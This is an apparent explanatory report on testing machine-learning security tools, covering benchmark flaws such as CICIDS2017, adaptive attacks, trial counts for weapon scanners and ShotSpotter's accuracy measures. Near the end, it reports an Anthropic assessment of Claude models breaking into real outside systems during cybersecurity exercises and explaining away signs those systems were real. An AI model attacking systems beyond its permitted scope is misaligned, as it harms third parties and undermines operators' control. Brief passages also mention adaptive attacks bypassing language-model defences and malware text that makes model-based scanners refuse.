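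VulDeePecker detected 82% of the vulnerable samples at a false positive rate of 2.9%. A much simpler model that looked only at short runs of tokens detected 96%. Arp and colleagues conclude that VulDeePecker relied on incidental patterns in the dataset. They admit that their analysis of which tokens it used is hard to interpret, but the simple model's score is strong evidence that a program could do well on this dataset without analyzing what the code does.

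Researchers who use language models still cut off code in this way. Evertz, Risse and colleagues found in *Chasing Shadows* (2025) that about 49% of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, a common limit on model input. They reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in each.

### Leaked test data

Data snooping is easy to commit by accident because it can happen before training begins. Arp and colleagues often saw researchers calculate how distinctive each word was across a whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets, so the training data carried information about the test set. Developers make a similar mistake when they choose a model's features after looking at test results, or when they train on files newer than the test files, a mistake that TESSERACT measured.

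Outsiders may be unable to rule out a leak of test data into a language model's training, since many companies no longer disclose what their models trained on. Evertz and colleagues tested the effect of a leak by adding 20% of the test data to the examples they used to adapt a model to its task. The F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and larger leaks raised it almost in proportion. A developer could easily mistake a gain of that size for a real improvement in the detector.

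### Rare threats and conspicuous attacks

Even a correct score can mislead if researchers ignore the base rate. Arp and colleagues note that a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises about as many false alarms as real ones even when there are only 100 harmless items for every threat. Only three of the 30 papers fully committed this base-rate fallacy, but ten used performance measures that didn't suit the task, which can hide the fallacy.

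A laboratory attack can also be far more obvious than a real one. Kitsune is a neural-network system that looks for attacks in network traffic. Its developers recorded a simulated infection by Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, on a network of three PCs and nine devices. The attack starts 74 minutes into the 119-minute recording, and all normal activity seems to stop at that moment.

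Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a simple rule that counted the packets (small units of network data) in each ten-second window and flagged unusual counts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The researchers argue that detecting such a conspicuous attack can't justify a complex detector. They don't claim that Kitsune would miss other attacks, and they don't recommend the rule for real networks, where one infected device would probably add very little to the total traffic.

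### Why intrusion detection is unusually hard

Researchers had warned about such tests long before. Axelsson published his base-rate argument in 2000, and John McHugh criticised the design of the DARPA evaluations the same year. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation while so few organisations used it to detect network intrusions.

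One reason, according to "Outside the Closed World", is that machine learning is better at finding more examples of something familiar than at finding something new. Many intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data covers everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title, and real traffic varies too much for that. Unusual traffic is also often harmless, so an analyst who gets an alarm still has to work out whether anything is wrong.

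Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, whereas an intrusion detector's false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can let in an attacker. Finally, realistic data is scarce because recordings of real networks contain private information, so researchers tend to rely on simulations like the Mirai recording.

Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, says Arp and colleagues' review continues this argument. He adds that drift makes security data obsolete very fast. Only part of Sommer and Paxson's argument applies to other tools. A malware classifier such as DREBIN learns from examples of both malware and harmless apps, so it doesn't have to treat everything unfamiliar as a threat. It still needs realistic data, and its mistakes can still have serious consequences.

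### Errors in the CICIDS2017 benchmark

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CICIDS2017 to provide better test data. It recorded five days of simulated attacks and ordinary use on a test network. The dataset has more than 2.8 million records. Each record is meant to summarise one network connection and is labelled as harmless or as one of 14 types of attack. Many researchers took high scores on the dataset as confirmation that the data was sound.

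Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, examined the data by hand and found several serious errors:

- Two computers end a connection by each sending a closing message, but the institute's software treated the first message as the end. It turned the leftover messages into separate records with the same label, and these made up 25.9% of the dataset.
- The institute labelled records by the computers involved and the time, without checking their content. Many "attacks" were failed or empty connections in which no attack took place.
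- An outdated tool produced the largest category, about 41% of all attack records, and a fault in the tool made the attack ineffective.

Engelen and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on the original data and on two corrected versions. The table gives F1 scores for two types of attack, along with accuracy over all records.

| | Original data | Leftover records merged | Failed connections relabelled as well |
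|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, F1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on websites, F1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Overall accuracy | 99% | 99% | 99% |

A botnet is a group of infected computers controlled through an attacker's server. In the recording, that server rejected two out of three connections from the infected computers. The model learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic, and the benchmark scored this as correct whenever the failed connection had a botnet label. On a real network, such a detector might flag a computer with a harmless connection fault and miss an infected one that connected to the attacker's server. The fall from 0.60 to 0.53 suggests that part of the model's score also came from recognising leftover records.

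Overall accuracy concealed the problem because botnet records made up only 0.07% of the original data.

The score of 0.99 also needs some caution, because the model may have replaced one shortcut with another. For these tests, Engelen and colleagues counted the failed botnet connections as harmless, and the absence of a failure then became one of the model's main clues for botnet traffic.

Other researchers have since found more errors. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) also examined the dataset's 2018 successor in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated packets, misordered packets and mislabeled attacks.

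The dataset is still one of the most used in the field, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). That study started from a corrected version and also removed exact duplicates and records with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 records of port scans, in which an attacker looks for ways into a network, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' corrected version. If most of the missing records were duplicates, anyone who split the data at random would have trained and tested a model on copies of the same records.

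Newer benchmarks can have the same faults. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that a recent dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices also contains misleading clues in its network addresses and times.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

Even a flawless recording would not measure resistance to evasion. To measure that, Biggio writes, testers have to simulate attacks against the specific system rather than rely on data they have already collected.

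Suppose testers try every attack on a list *L* against each malicious file. Let *R*(*L*) be the share of files that the detector catches whichever of these attacks they use. Real attackers can choose from a larger set, *A*, which includes everything on the list. An extra attack can only reduce the share of files that the detector always catches, so

*R*(*A*) ≤ *R*(*L*)

Testing against a fixed list of attacks therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness, and the true figure could be far lower. A detector might catch 95 of 100 malicious files under every listed attack, but only 10 once someone finds its particular weakness. Skylight's researchers needed about a week to find such a weakness in Cylance's model. Published lists also become less useful over time, because developers can train their models on them.

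Fixed lists are still useful because they are easy to run, repeatable, and allow a fair comparison between products. A tool that fails one certainly has a problem, but passing is much weaker evidence that a tool works.

In an adaptive attack, the tester studies a defence and designs an attack for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to get past all 13 of the published defences they tested against inputs altered to fool a model. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, so the result shows that developers can test their own defences too weakly. It is not a failure rate for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 as instructive examples. Fomin notes that Nasr and colleagues similarly used adaptive attacks in 2025 to bypass twelve recent language model defences.

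How much the tester should know about the defence is debatable. Arp and colleagues recommend full knowledge where possible, on the long-standing principle that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. Many real attackers know far less, and the phishers Apruzzese and colleagues studied needed only simple visual tricks. A test with full knowledge may therefore exaggerate the danger from ordinary criminals. But it better shows what a determined attacker could do, and one such attacker can publish or sell a method that others can use without any skill.

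### Which test fault hid each failure?

The table matches each failure to the test fault that most likely hid it. A link counts as established if researchers demonstrated it, documents confirm it or the organisation responsible acknowledged it. The other links are inferences from the known facts.

The link between flawed testing and later failure is clearest for research models, because other researchers could repeat the tests with the flaw removed. For commercial products, outsiders usually know what went wrong in use but not what the vendor tested before release. Evolv is an exception, because the stadium test found that its system missed knives, and the public version of the report omitted this finding.

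| Case | Probable test fault | Established | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv scanners missed knives | Buyers saw an incomplete test report | The public version omitted the failures | The omission influenced schools such as Utica's |
| New York subway pilot found no guns | No known number of guns passed through the scanners | Police published no figure for missed weapons | The pilot could not have measured misses |
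| No alert at Antioch High School | Testing did not cover the school's own camera layout | Nothing; the cause is still in dispute | A walk-through with a replica would have exposed the gap |
| Armed police at Kenwood High School | Nobody rehearsed a cancelled alert | The principal overlooked the cancellation | A full rehearsal would have revealed the risk |
| Cylance passed altered malware | Spurious features; no sufficiently strong adaptive attack | The model gave too much weight to certain features | Cylance's own tests did not look for this |
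| Proofpoint exposed its filter's scores | The threat model ignored copying of the filter | Email headers contained the scores | Nobody tested what outsiders could learn from them |
| Phishing detectors missed known brands | Out-of-date reference pictures | Newer pictures improved several research models | Commercial detectors have the same fault |
| Text in malware made language models refuse | Tests left out text aimed at the model | The text blocked some models' analysis | Scanner developers had not tested for refusals |
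| Language models flagged safe code | Tests had too few safe samples that look dangerous | Models did badly on AWS's closely matched samples | Easier tests had hidden the weakness |
| Android malware detectors declined | Data snooping and an unrealistic share of malware | TESSERACT measured both effects | None needed for the research models |
| Air Force program failed on a second sensor | Sampling bias: too narrow a range of views | An Air Force general blamed the training data | The first test used the same narrow range |
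| Deepfake detectors failed on newer fakes | Sampling bias: old or easy fakes | Retraining on new material restored much of the audio performance | Old data also explains most of the image failures |
| Facebook missed the Christchurch broadcast | Sampling bias: no first-person footage of attacks | Facebook acknowledged the lack of footage | Its tests had the same gap as its training data |

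## What should a test before deployment include?

Before testing a security tool, a school or company should decide which results would lead it to reject the tool. Buyers who decide after seeing the results can find a reason to accept almost any of them, especially if they have already paid for the equipment and told parents or staff about it.

### Setting limits in advance

The buyer needs a list of specific threats. "Weapons" is too vague because a scanner may detect some weapons better than others. Evolv's scanner, for example, was much better at finding guns than knives. A school might list handguns, long guns and knives above a certain size, and set a maximum miss rate for each. A company choosing an email filter might list malicious attachments, fake login pages and payment scams that contain no link.

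The limit on false alarms depends on how many alarms the staff can check. If 1,000 students arrive each morning and the guards have time to search 20 of them properly, the false positive rate can't be higher than 2%. Nobody can calculate a tolerable miss rate for guns in the same way, but the buyer can run the same test items through whatever the tool would replace, such as a metal detector or a bag search, and require the new tool to miss fewer.

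If no threshold satisfies both limits, the tool fails the test. The school could still hire more guards and accept more alarms, but it would know how many of each before signing the contract.

### One setting for both error rates

The tester should choose the threshold on one dataset, then run the test on another without changing it. The miss rate and the false positive rate must both come from that one setting, or a vendor can quote the best figure for each from different settings. In AWS's benchmark of code review, for example, GPT-5.4 had few misses with one prompt and relatively few false positives with the other, but neither prompt achieved both.

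The software version matters for the same reason. If the vendor updates the model during the test, the results combine the performance of two different products. If the vendor updates it afterward, the test should be repeated with the same items, at least in a shorter form.

As with malware detectors, the test material should be newer than the model's training data. It should also come from the place where the tool will be used, because a thousand teenagers and their bags are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory than a weapon is.

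### The Wi-Fi sensor at Hempfield

In December 2025 the Hempfield Area School District, near Pittsburgh, installed an experimental weapon sensor at five doorways of its high school. The sensor, called Wi-AI, detects possible hidden weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that in laboratory tests by its maker, CurvePoint, the sensor identified concealed weapons with 95% accuracy and had a 4% false positive rate. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, acknowledged that a real school might contain weapons or hiding places that the model had not been trained on.

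Even the false positive rates measured in the laboratory would have caused problems at a busy entrance. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, the first district to try the sensor, described high schools where 1,000 students come through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. At a 4% false positive rate, staff would face 40 false alarms in that time, or about one every 30 seconds.

By November 2026, Hempfield had switched the sensor off. It had raised many false alarms over binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made the sensor its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%". Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and described Hempfield as a test site,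 not an operational deployment.

The terms of the pilot made it easy to stop. Reese reports that districts would sign a contract only if the sensor met certain performance targets. Installation was free, and Hempfield had agreed to pay a monitoring fee of $60,000 a year for three years. The district will now get its money back. It had also kept using its ordinary walk-through detectors. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the district decided to buy more of them for its five elementary schools, using $121,000 from a federal grant. A district that had replaced its old detectors with the new sensor would have found it much harder to admit that the sensor didn't work.

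The pilot was weaker as a measurement. Neither the district nor the company has published a false positive rate from the school or said how many weapons testers deliberately carried past the sensors, so outsiders don't know how often the system missed weapons. If the 95% target meant the share of all results that were correct, it was a poor target, because so few students carry weapons that a system that never raised an alarm could meet it. CurvePoint had also trained the model only on handguns and long guns, so a successful pilot would not have shown whether the system could detect knives.

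The sensors kept collecting training data from Hempfield's students during the pilot. This would normally make a tool look better, because the model can learn what that school's bags look like. The sensors still confused binders with weapons, so their failure is stronger evidence against them.

### How many trials are enough?

Testers can measure false alarms during ordinary use, but to measure missed threats they have to send real or simulated threats through the tool, and they tend to stop too soon.

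Suppose a scanner catches the test weapon on every one of *n* passes. If its true miss rate is *m*, and the passes are independent, the chance of such a perfect score is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

After 60 passes without a miss, the upper bound on the scanner's miss rate is 4.9%, meaning that a scanner with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less than one time in 20. The tester can therefore claim, at best, a miss rate "under 5%". A claim of "under 1%" needs 299 passes without a miss. The table shows how many passes each claim needs with zero, one or two misses.

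| Claim about the miss rate | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before starting, the tester has to pick the number of passes and the number of misses allowed. A tester who plans 299 passes, sees a miss and carries on until the total looks acceptable gives the scanner extra chances to pass the test, so the 5% error rate no longer applies.

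Good products can also fail these tests. A scanner with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 passes without a miss only 22% of the time. One with a miss rate of 0.1% would do so about three-quarters of the time. A vendor who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a product with a miss rate far below the limit, or a longer test that allows a few misses.

The formula also assumes that each pass is an independent trial. If one officer carries the same pistol in the same holster 299 times, the result may describe only that pistol in that holster. If testers instead use ten weapons for 30 passes each, and the scanner always catches some weapons and always misses others, the 300 passes contain only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. Varying the weapon, the bag, the carrier and the walking speed gives more information than repeating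 the same pass.

A test needs a separate sample for each type of threat it reports on. Testing five types with 60 passes each gives 300 passes, but supports only a miss rate "under 5%" for any one type. The combined miss rate would be "under 1%" only if real threats came in the same proportions as the test items. Getting every type below 1% would take 1,495 passes. At ten seconds a pass, that is a little over four hours of walking, a small effort before a district spends millions of dollars. By comparison, the only public detection rate for knives on Evolv's Express scanner comes from 24 passes.

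Files and emails are easier still to test, since a computer can run thousands overnight. Drills with a replica gun in front of school cameras are hard to repeat, and even 29 may be unrealistic. A school that can manage only ten should say that ten successes are still consistent with a miss rate as high as 26%.

### Why the bound fails against an attacker

A bound from random trials applies to threats that arrive in the same way as the test items. An attacker who studies the tool doesn't choose at random. If threats come in several forms, and *w*ᵢ is the share that come in form *i* and *m*ᵢ is the miss rate for that form, then

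Average miss rate = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

The test estimates this average, but for someone who knows the tool's weakest point, the miss rate is the largest single *m*ᵢ. Suppose a scanner catches every weapon except those carried in one unusual way, which one carrier in 200 uses. Its average miss rate is 0.5%. A test of 299 random passes has a 22% chance of never including that method, in which case the scanner gets a perfect score. It would then be correct to conclude that the scanner misses fewer than 1% of weapons, but anyone who discovers the weakness can carry a weapon through every time.

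More random trials would make the average more precise but could still fail to find the weak point. Testers have to search for it, using what they learn from each miss or near miss to choose the next attempt.

An attacker may also get several tries, as with Cylance's antivirus. This is less of a risk for a weapons scanner, because a person who is caught at the door may not get a second try.

### How strong should the test attacker be?

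Researchers disagree about how much help to give testers looking for weak points. One group wants to assume a worst-case attacker who knows how the defence works and can try as often as necessary. Anish Athalye and colleagues, whose 2018 work made this approach influential, wrote that it was "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially". Their reason was that most of the defences they examined had only made the model harder to attack with the usual mathematics, and a modest change of method got round them.

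In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the main guidance on such attacks from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) say that people who propose a defence should try to break it themselves, because new defences often look powerful and then fail against attacks that nobody had foreseen. They cite Tramèr and colleagues' attacks and an earlier case in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. They admit that this testing is slow and difficult enough that many do it badly.

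Critics reply that worst-case tests give the attacker things a real one would have to steal. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows some or all of the hospital's access logs. Even the version with partial knowledge requires about 24,700 access records a week, while Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who works every day would see 140. Their estimate leaves out whatever the attacker learns from watching colleagues, but even ten times as many records would fall far short. An accomplice in the IT department could supply enough records, but could probably also bypass the detector altogether.

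Eykholt and colleagues also object that worst-case testing examines the model apart from the system around it, so a defence counts only if it changes the model or filters its inputs. All 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolkit are of these two kinds. A company might do better by detecting attackers while they prepare. Most attacks begin by probing the model with many slightly different inputs, and Eykholt and colleagues found that this probing differs so much from normal use that simple checks could stop existing attacks early.

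That argument is strong for services that run on the vendor's own computers. With recent methods, an attacker who sees only a model's verdicts typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Hundreds of near-identical files from one account would stand out. The argument is much weaker for products that customers install themselves. Skylight's researchers studied their own copy of Cylance's antivirus, so the vendor had no comparable chance to spot the probing.

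### What resistance to attack costs

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, approach the question through cost. A robust model, meaning one trained to resist altered inputs, usually makes more ordinary mistakes, and training it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Their simplified comparison assumes that attacks always fool a normal model but fool a robust one only as often as ordinary inputs do. Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *r* the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Leaving training costs aside, the two models cost the same overall when the robust one loses this much accuracy:

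Break-even loss = *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*)

If the normal model is 95% accurate, one input in 100 is an attack and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should focus on ordinary accuracy and deal with attacks by changing the surrounding system.

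The answer depends heavily on *r* and *p*, which few companies know. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss rises to about 48 points. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, it drops back to 0.94. The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but criminals who find a reliable way past a filter will presumably use it more often. Raff and colleagues name fraud, malware and intrusion detection as areas where the risk is particularly relevant, so their advice to "most companies" fits tools in these areas least well.

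The evidence from real attacks partly supports each side. ID.me, a company that verified people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had passed the same company's checks with fake driving licences and wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Attacks are clearly common when there is money to be made, and many attackers, like the phishers in Apruzzese and colleagues' study, use simple tricks.

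The two groups measure different things, so a buyer doesn't have to choose between them. Testing the model alone, using skilled people who know how it works, shows how bad its weakest point is, while testing the whole system, using people with a real attacker's access, shows how easily someone could exploit that weakness. Both results would have helped in the Cylance dispute, in which nobody published a success rate against the complete product.

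The testing effort should match the threat. For a malware filter, it makes sense to pay specialists to attack a copy of the model for several weeks, because thousands of criminals can use one successful method. For a school scanner, volunteers who each hide a test item however they like would probably reveal more than a laboratory study of the sensor. In either case, the report should give the testers' time, access and number of attempts, because a buyer cannot weigh a claim like "robust against attack" without them. For example, it might state the result as "Three specialists with a copy of the model found no bypass in two weeks."

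Vassilev and colleagues expect such testing to prevent many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers, but they warn that it can't prove a model safe. That is one reason to follow CERT/CC's advice and put a different kind of detector behind the first.

### From the alarm to the response

A detection rate measures only the first step in stopping a threat. If a camera system detects 95% of drawn guns, its reviewers forward 95% of those alerts and the school responds in time to 90% of those forwarded, the school acts in time on 81% of drawn guns. The test should therefore start when a test item is placed in front of the installed equipment and end when a guard, analyst or police dispatcher acts. It should use the regular staff on an ordinary shift rather than the vendor's engineers, who will know what to expect.

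Most organisations could not run a drill like this 60 times, but they can test the detector separately on hundreds of items and run the complete procedure a few times. Five complete runs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they will usually expose a badly designed procedure. A fault that appears in half of all runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five.

Some test runs should be false alarms that a reviewer cancels partway through, like the one at Kenwood High School. The tester should measure how long the cancellation takes to reach each person who received the alert.

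Other runs should leave the tool unable to answer. Testers can disconnect a camera, interrupt the network, send a file too large for the scanner to open, or send a day's emails in ten minutes. If the tool uses a language model, they can also check what the surrounding software does when the model refuses to answer. In each case they should record whether the item waits for another check or passes through, and how long it takes someone to notice the failure. The miss rate should include threats that pass because the tool was offline. The customer needs to know if the scanner will let everyone through when the network fails, even if the vendor can reasonably object that the failure is the customer's fault.

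### Checking the test environment

The test itself can be faulty, as the ineffective attacks in the CICIDS2017 recording showed. Testers should confirm that a simulated attack works on an unprotected computer before they score a detector on it.

A simulated attack can also reach real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the exercises, which an outside partner had built, left the models connected.

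Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and that its own pre-release tests had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. But it also blames the set-up, and believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. A tester can check that the test network is isolated by trying to reach an outside address from inside it before the exercise begins, and by watching for outside connections while the exercise runs. The instructions also failed to say which systems the models were allowed to attack, which would be easy to correct.

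Anthropic's first search for the incidents covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed one of the four. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Automatically blocking outside connections would have taken less work than either search.

Physical tests carry a similar danger. A school that sends someone past its cameras with a replica gun has to make sure the police know about the drill, including officers who come on duty during it.

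### What NIST recommends so far

NIST's guidance on AI testing is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. The attack guidance by Vassilev and colleagues describes methods of attack and the limits of known defences. By design, it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so it sets no maximum miss rate for a weapons scanner or an email filter.

NIST's newest document on test design, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The document is a draft, and public comments on it closed on 6 October. A contributor to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, welcomed the fact that the method has organisations state their objectives before they decide what to measure. The contributor had seen organisations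 become "very good at demonstrating that an assessment was completed" without showing that it had covered the right risk. A school runs the same risk if it has a certificate for its scanner but has never tested whether the scanner detects a knife.

NIST has also piloted an evaluation that combines three kinds of test (NIST, 2025). Evaluators tested models directly, had people try to make them misbehave, and observed ordinary testers using them, then brought the results together. A security tool needs a similar combination, although the pilot was a first trial of the method and not a standard for such products.

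ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports NIST's complaint that common evaluations often confuse different measures of performance or omit the uncertainty in their results. An example of the second problem is a perfect score on 60 trials reported without an upper bound on the failure rate. A separate draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated tests of language models and would be more useful for testing an AI code reviewer than a scanner at a door.

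In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data to keep the answers out of training data. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the programme's first three subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, all involving image analysis. NIST is also preparing a general standard for AI testing, but still listed it as a draft outline in August 2026. Even a finished draft would go to a standards organisation as a proposal and could change there. Schools and companies that buy security tools in the meantime will therefore have to write their own pass marks into the contract.

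## How can misses be found once a tool is in use?

A pass mark in a contract is useful only if the buyer can tell whether the tool still meets it a year later. Staff check each alarm, but hardly anyone checks the bags, files and emails that a tool lets through, so its miss rate stays unknown unless someone looks for misses. The New York subway pilot, for example, counted false alarms but not missed weapons. Drift detectors can show that the inputs have changed, but they don't count misses either.

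### How ShotSpotter's errors are counted

ShotSpotter, which many US police departments use, uses outdoor microphones to detect gunfire and estimate where it came from. Software classifies each loud bang. An employee of the maker, SoundThinking, then reviews the recording and decides, ideally within a minute, whether to alert the police.

SoundThinking says ShotSpotter is 97% accurate. It commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which calculated 97.63% for 2022 and found that customers had reported false alerts 0.36% of the time. Critics at the University of Michigan (2022) say the 97% figure ignores false positives. The audit does count them as errors, but only when customers reported them. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was false, and nobody can report a shooting that the microphones missed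 and no witness noticed.

Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely report errors had inflated the result. Excluding the 10% of customers who reported errors least often lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point. This suggests that differences in reporting between customers had little effect, but the test can't reveal errors that no police department learns about.

New York's contract used another measure, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examined in June 2024:

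Contract score = alerts / (alerts + reported misses)

The reported misses include shootings that the microphones didn't pick up and shootings that the software or a reviewer wrongly dismissed. SoundThinking had to score at least 90% in each borough or give up some of its fees. The formula for that score resembles a detection rate, but it counts every alert as a success, even if the noise was a firework.

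In July 2022, ShotSpotter sent 95 alerts in Manhattan and the police reported 18 misses, for a score of 84%. Sending 67 more alerts, all of them false, would have raised the score to 90% without detecting any more shootings. The Comptroller later called this an incentive to over-report, though the incentive alone doesn't show that the company did so.

The auditors also counted how many alerts the police could confirm as shootings. Officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. The table shows how much the result depends on what counts as an error.

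| Measure | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth's accuracy, all customers, 2022 | Errors that customers reported and SoundThinking accepted | 97.6% |
| New York contract score, June 2023 | Misses that the police reported | Above 90% in every borough |
| Alerts not judged unfounded, June 2023 | Alerts that officers traced to something else, such as firecrackers | 95% |
| Alerts confirmed as shootings, June 2023 | Every alert that officers could not confirm | 13% |

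### Does unconfirmed mean false?

SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing" because revolvers don't eject shell casings, people who fire from cars may take the casings with them, and victims and witnesses often leave or refuse to talk. The company attached recordings that it said were plainly gunfire, although the police had never confirmed those shootings. It chose the recordings itself, so they can't show how common such cases are.

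The company is right that 13% is a minimum. The evidence from June 2023 is consistent with a precision anywhere between 13% and 95%. The Comptroller overstated the evidence in a 2025 press release by saying that ShotSpotter sent officers to "car backfires and other loud noises" nearly 87% of the time, although officers had identified a harmless cause for only 5% of the alerts.

SoundThinking says that people report only 20% to 25% of gunfire in New York to 911, which can narrow the range. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a matching 911 call. The police count an alert as confirmed if a caller reports a shooting, so those 89 should be all the alerts with a matching call. If those 89 shootings are 20% to 25% of the real total, there were between 356 and 445 real shootings, or 38% to 47% of the alerts.

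This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much gunfire goes unreported. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution report that puts the share at 88%, and with that figure the same calculation gives 79%. But judging by its title, the report used ShotSpotter's data. If it counted false alerts as unreported shootings, its 88% figure is too high.

Investigating a random sample of the unconfirmed alerts much more thoroughly would be a better way to settle the matter. Police could search nearby video, return in daylight to look for casings, and have outside experts judge the recordings without knowing what officers found. The police told the auditors that later investigation can confirm more shootings, but they don't record when this happens.

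### What cities decided

The Comptroller recommended that the police not renew the contract before a more thorough evaluation, but the police disagreed and went ahead with the renewal. In February 2025 the Comptroller refused to register it for a procedural reason unrelated to the audit: it included an optional extra year that city rules did not allow (New York City Comptroller, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). SoundThinking objected to the suggestion that its contracts lack penalties for poor performance. The contracts do have penalties, but the ones the auditors examined applied to misses, not false alarms.

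Other cities have reached different conclusions. Detroit renewed its ShotSpotter contract by five votes to four, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). In December 2026, Phoenix agreed to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on a competing system, FireFLY. In *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, Buchanan (2026) reports that police response times fell from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas with sensors. Faster responses are useful, but they don't show how many gunshots the sensors missed.

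Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 and is considering bids from nine companies, including SoundThinking. In October the city announced trials in six police districts to "independently evaluate vendors' claims", according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city has since changed its plan. On 18 November the city council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

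Chicago can't tell from crime figures how well a detector works. Homicides fell by about 32% in 2025 in the neighbourhoods that had lost their ShotSpotter sensors, but crime also fell in the parts of Phoenix that had FireFLY. A trial could measure misses directly if police fired test shots at recorded times and places without telling the company when.

### Checking a random sample of passed items

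The most direct way to find misses is to pick some passed items at random and examine them with a slower, more reliable method. If a tool passes *N* items and a check of *n* of them finds *x* threats, then

Estimated misses = *N* × *x* / *n*

Suppose an email filter blocks 9,000 malicious emails in a month and passes a million others. Analysts examine 3,000 of the passed emails, chosen at random, and find three malicious ones. Scaled up to all the passed emails, that gives an estimate of 1,000 misses and a detection rate of 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Because the estimate is based on only three malicious emails, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 2,900, and the detection rate from 76% to 98%.

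Analysts can improve the estimate by checking more of the passed emails that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose there are 20,000 such emails.

| Group | Emails passed | Checked | Malicious | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 500 |
| All lower scores | 980,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 490 |

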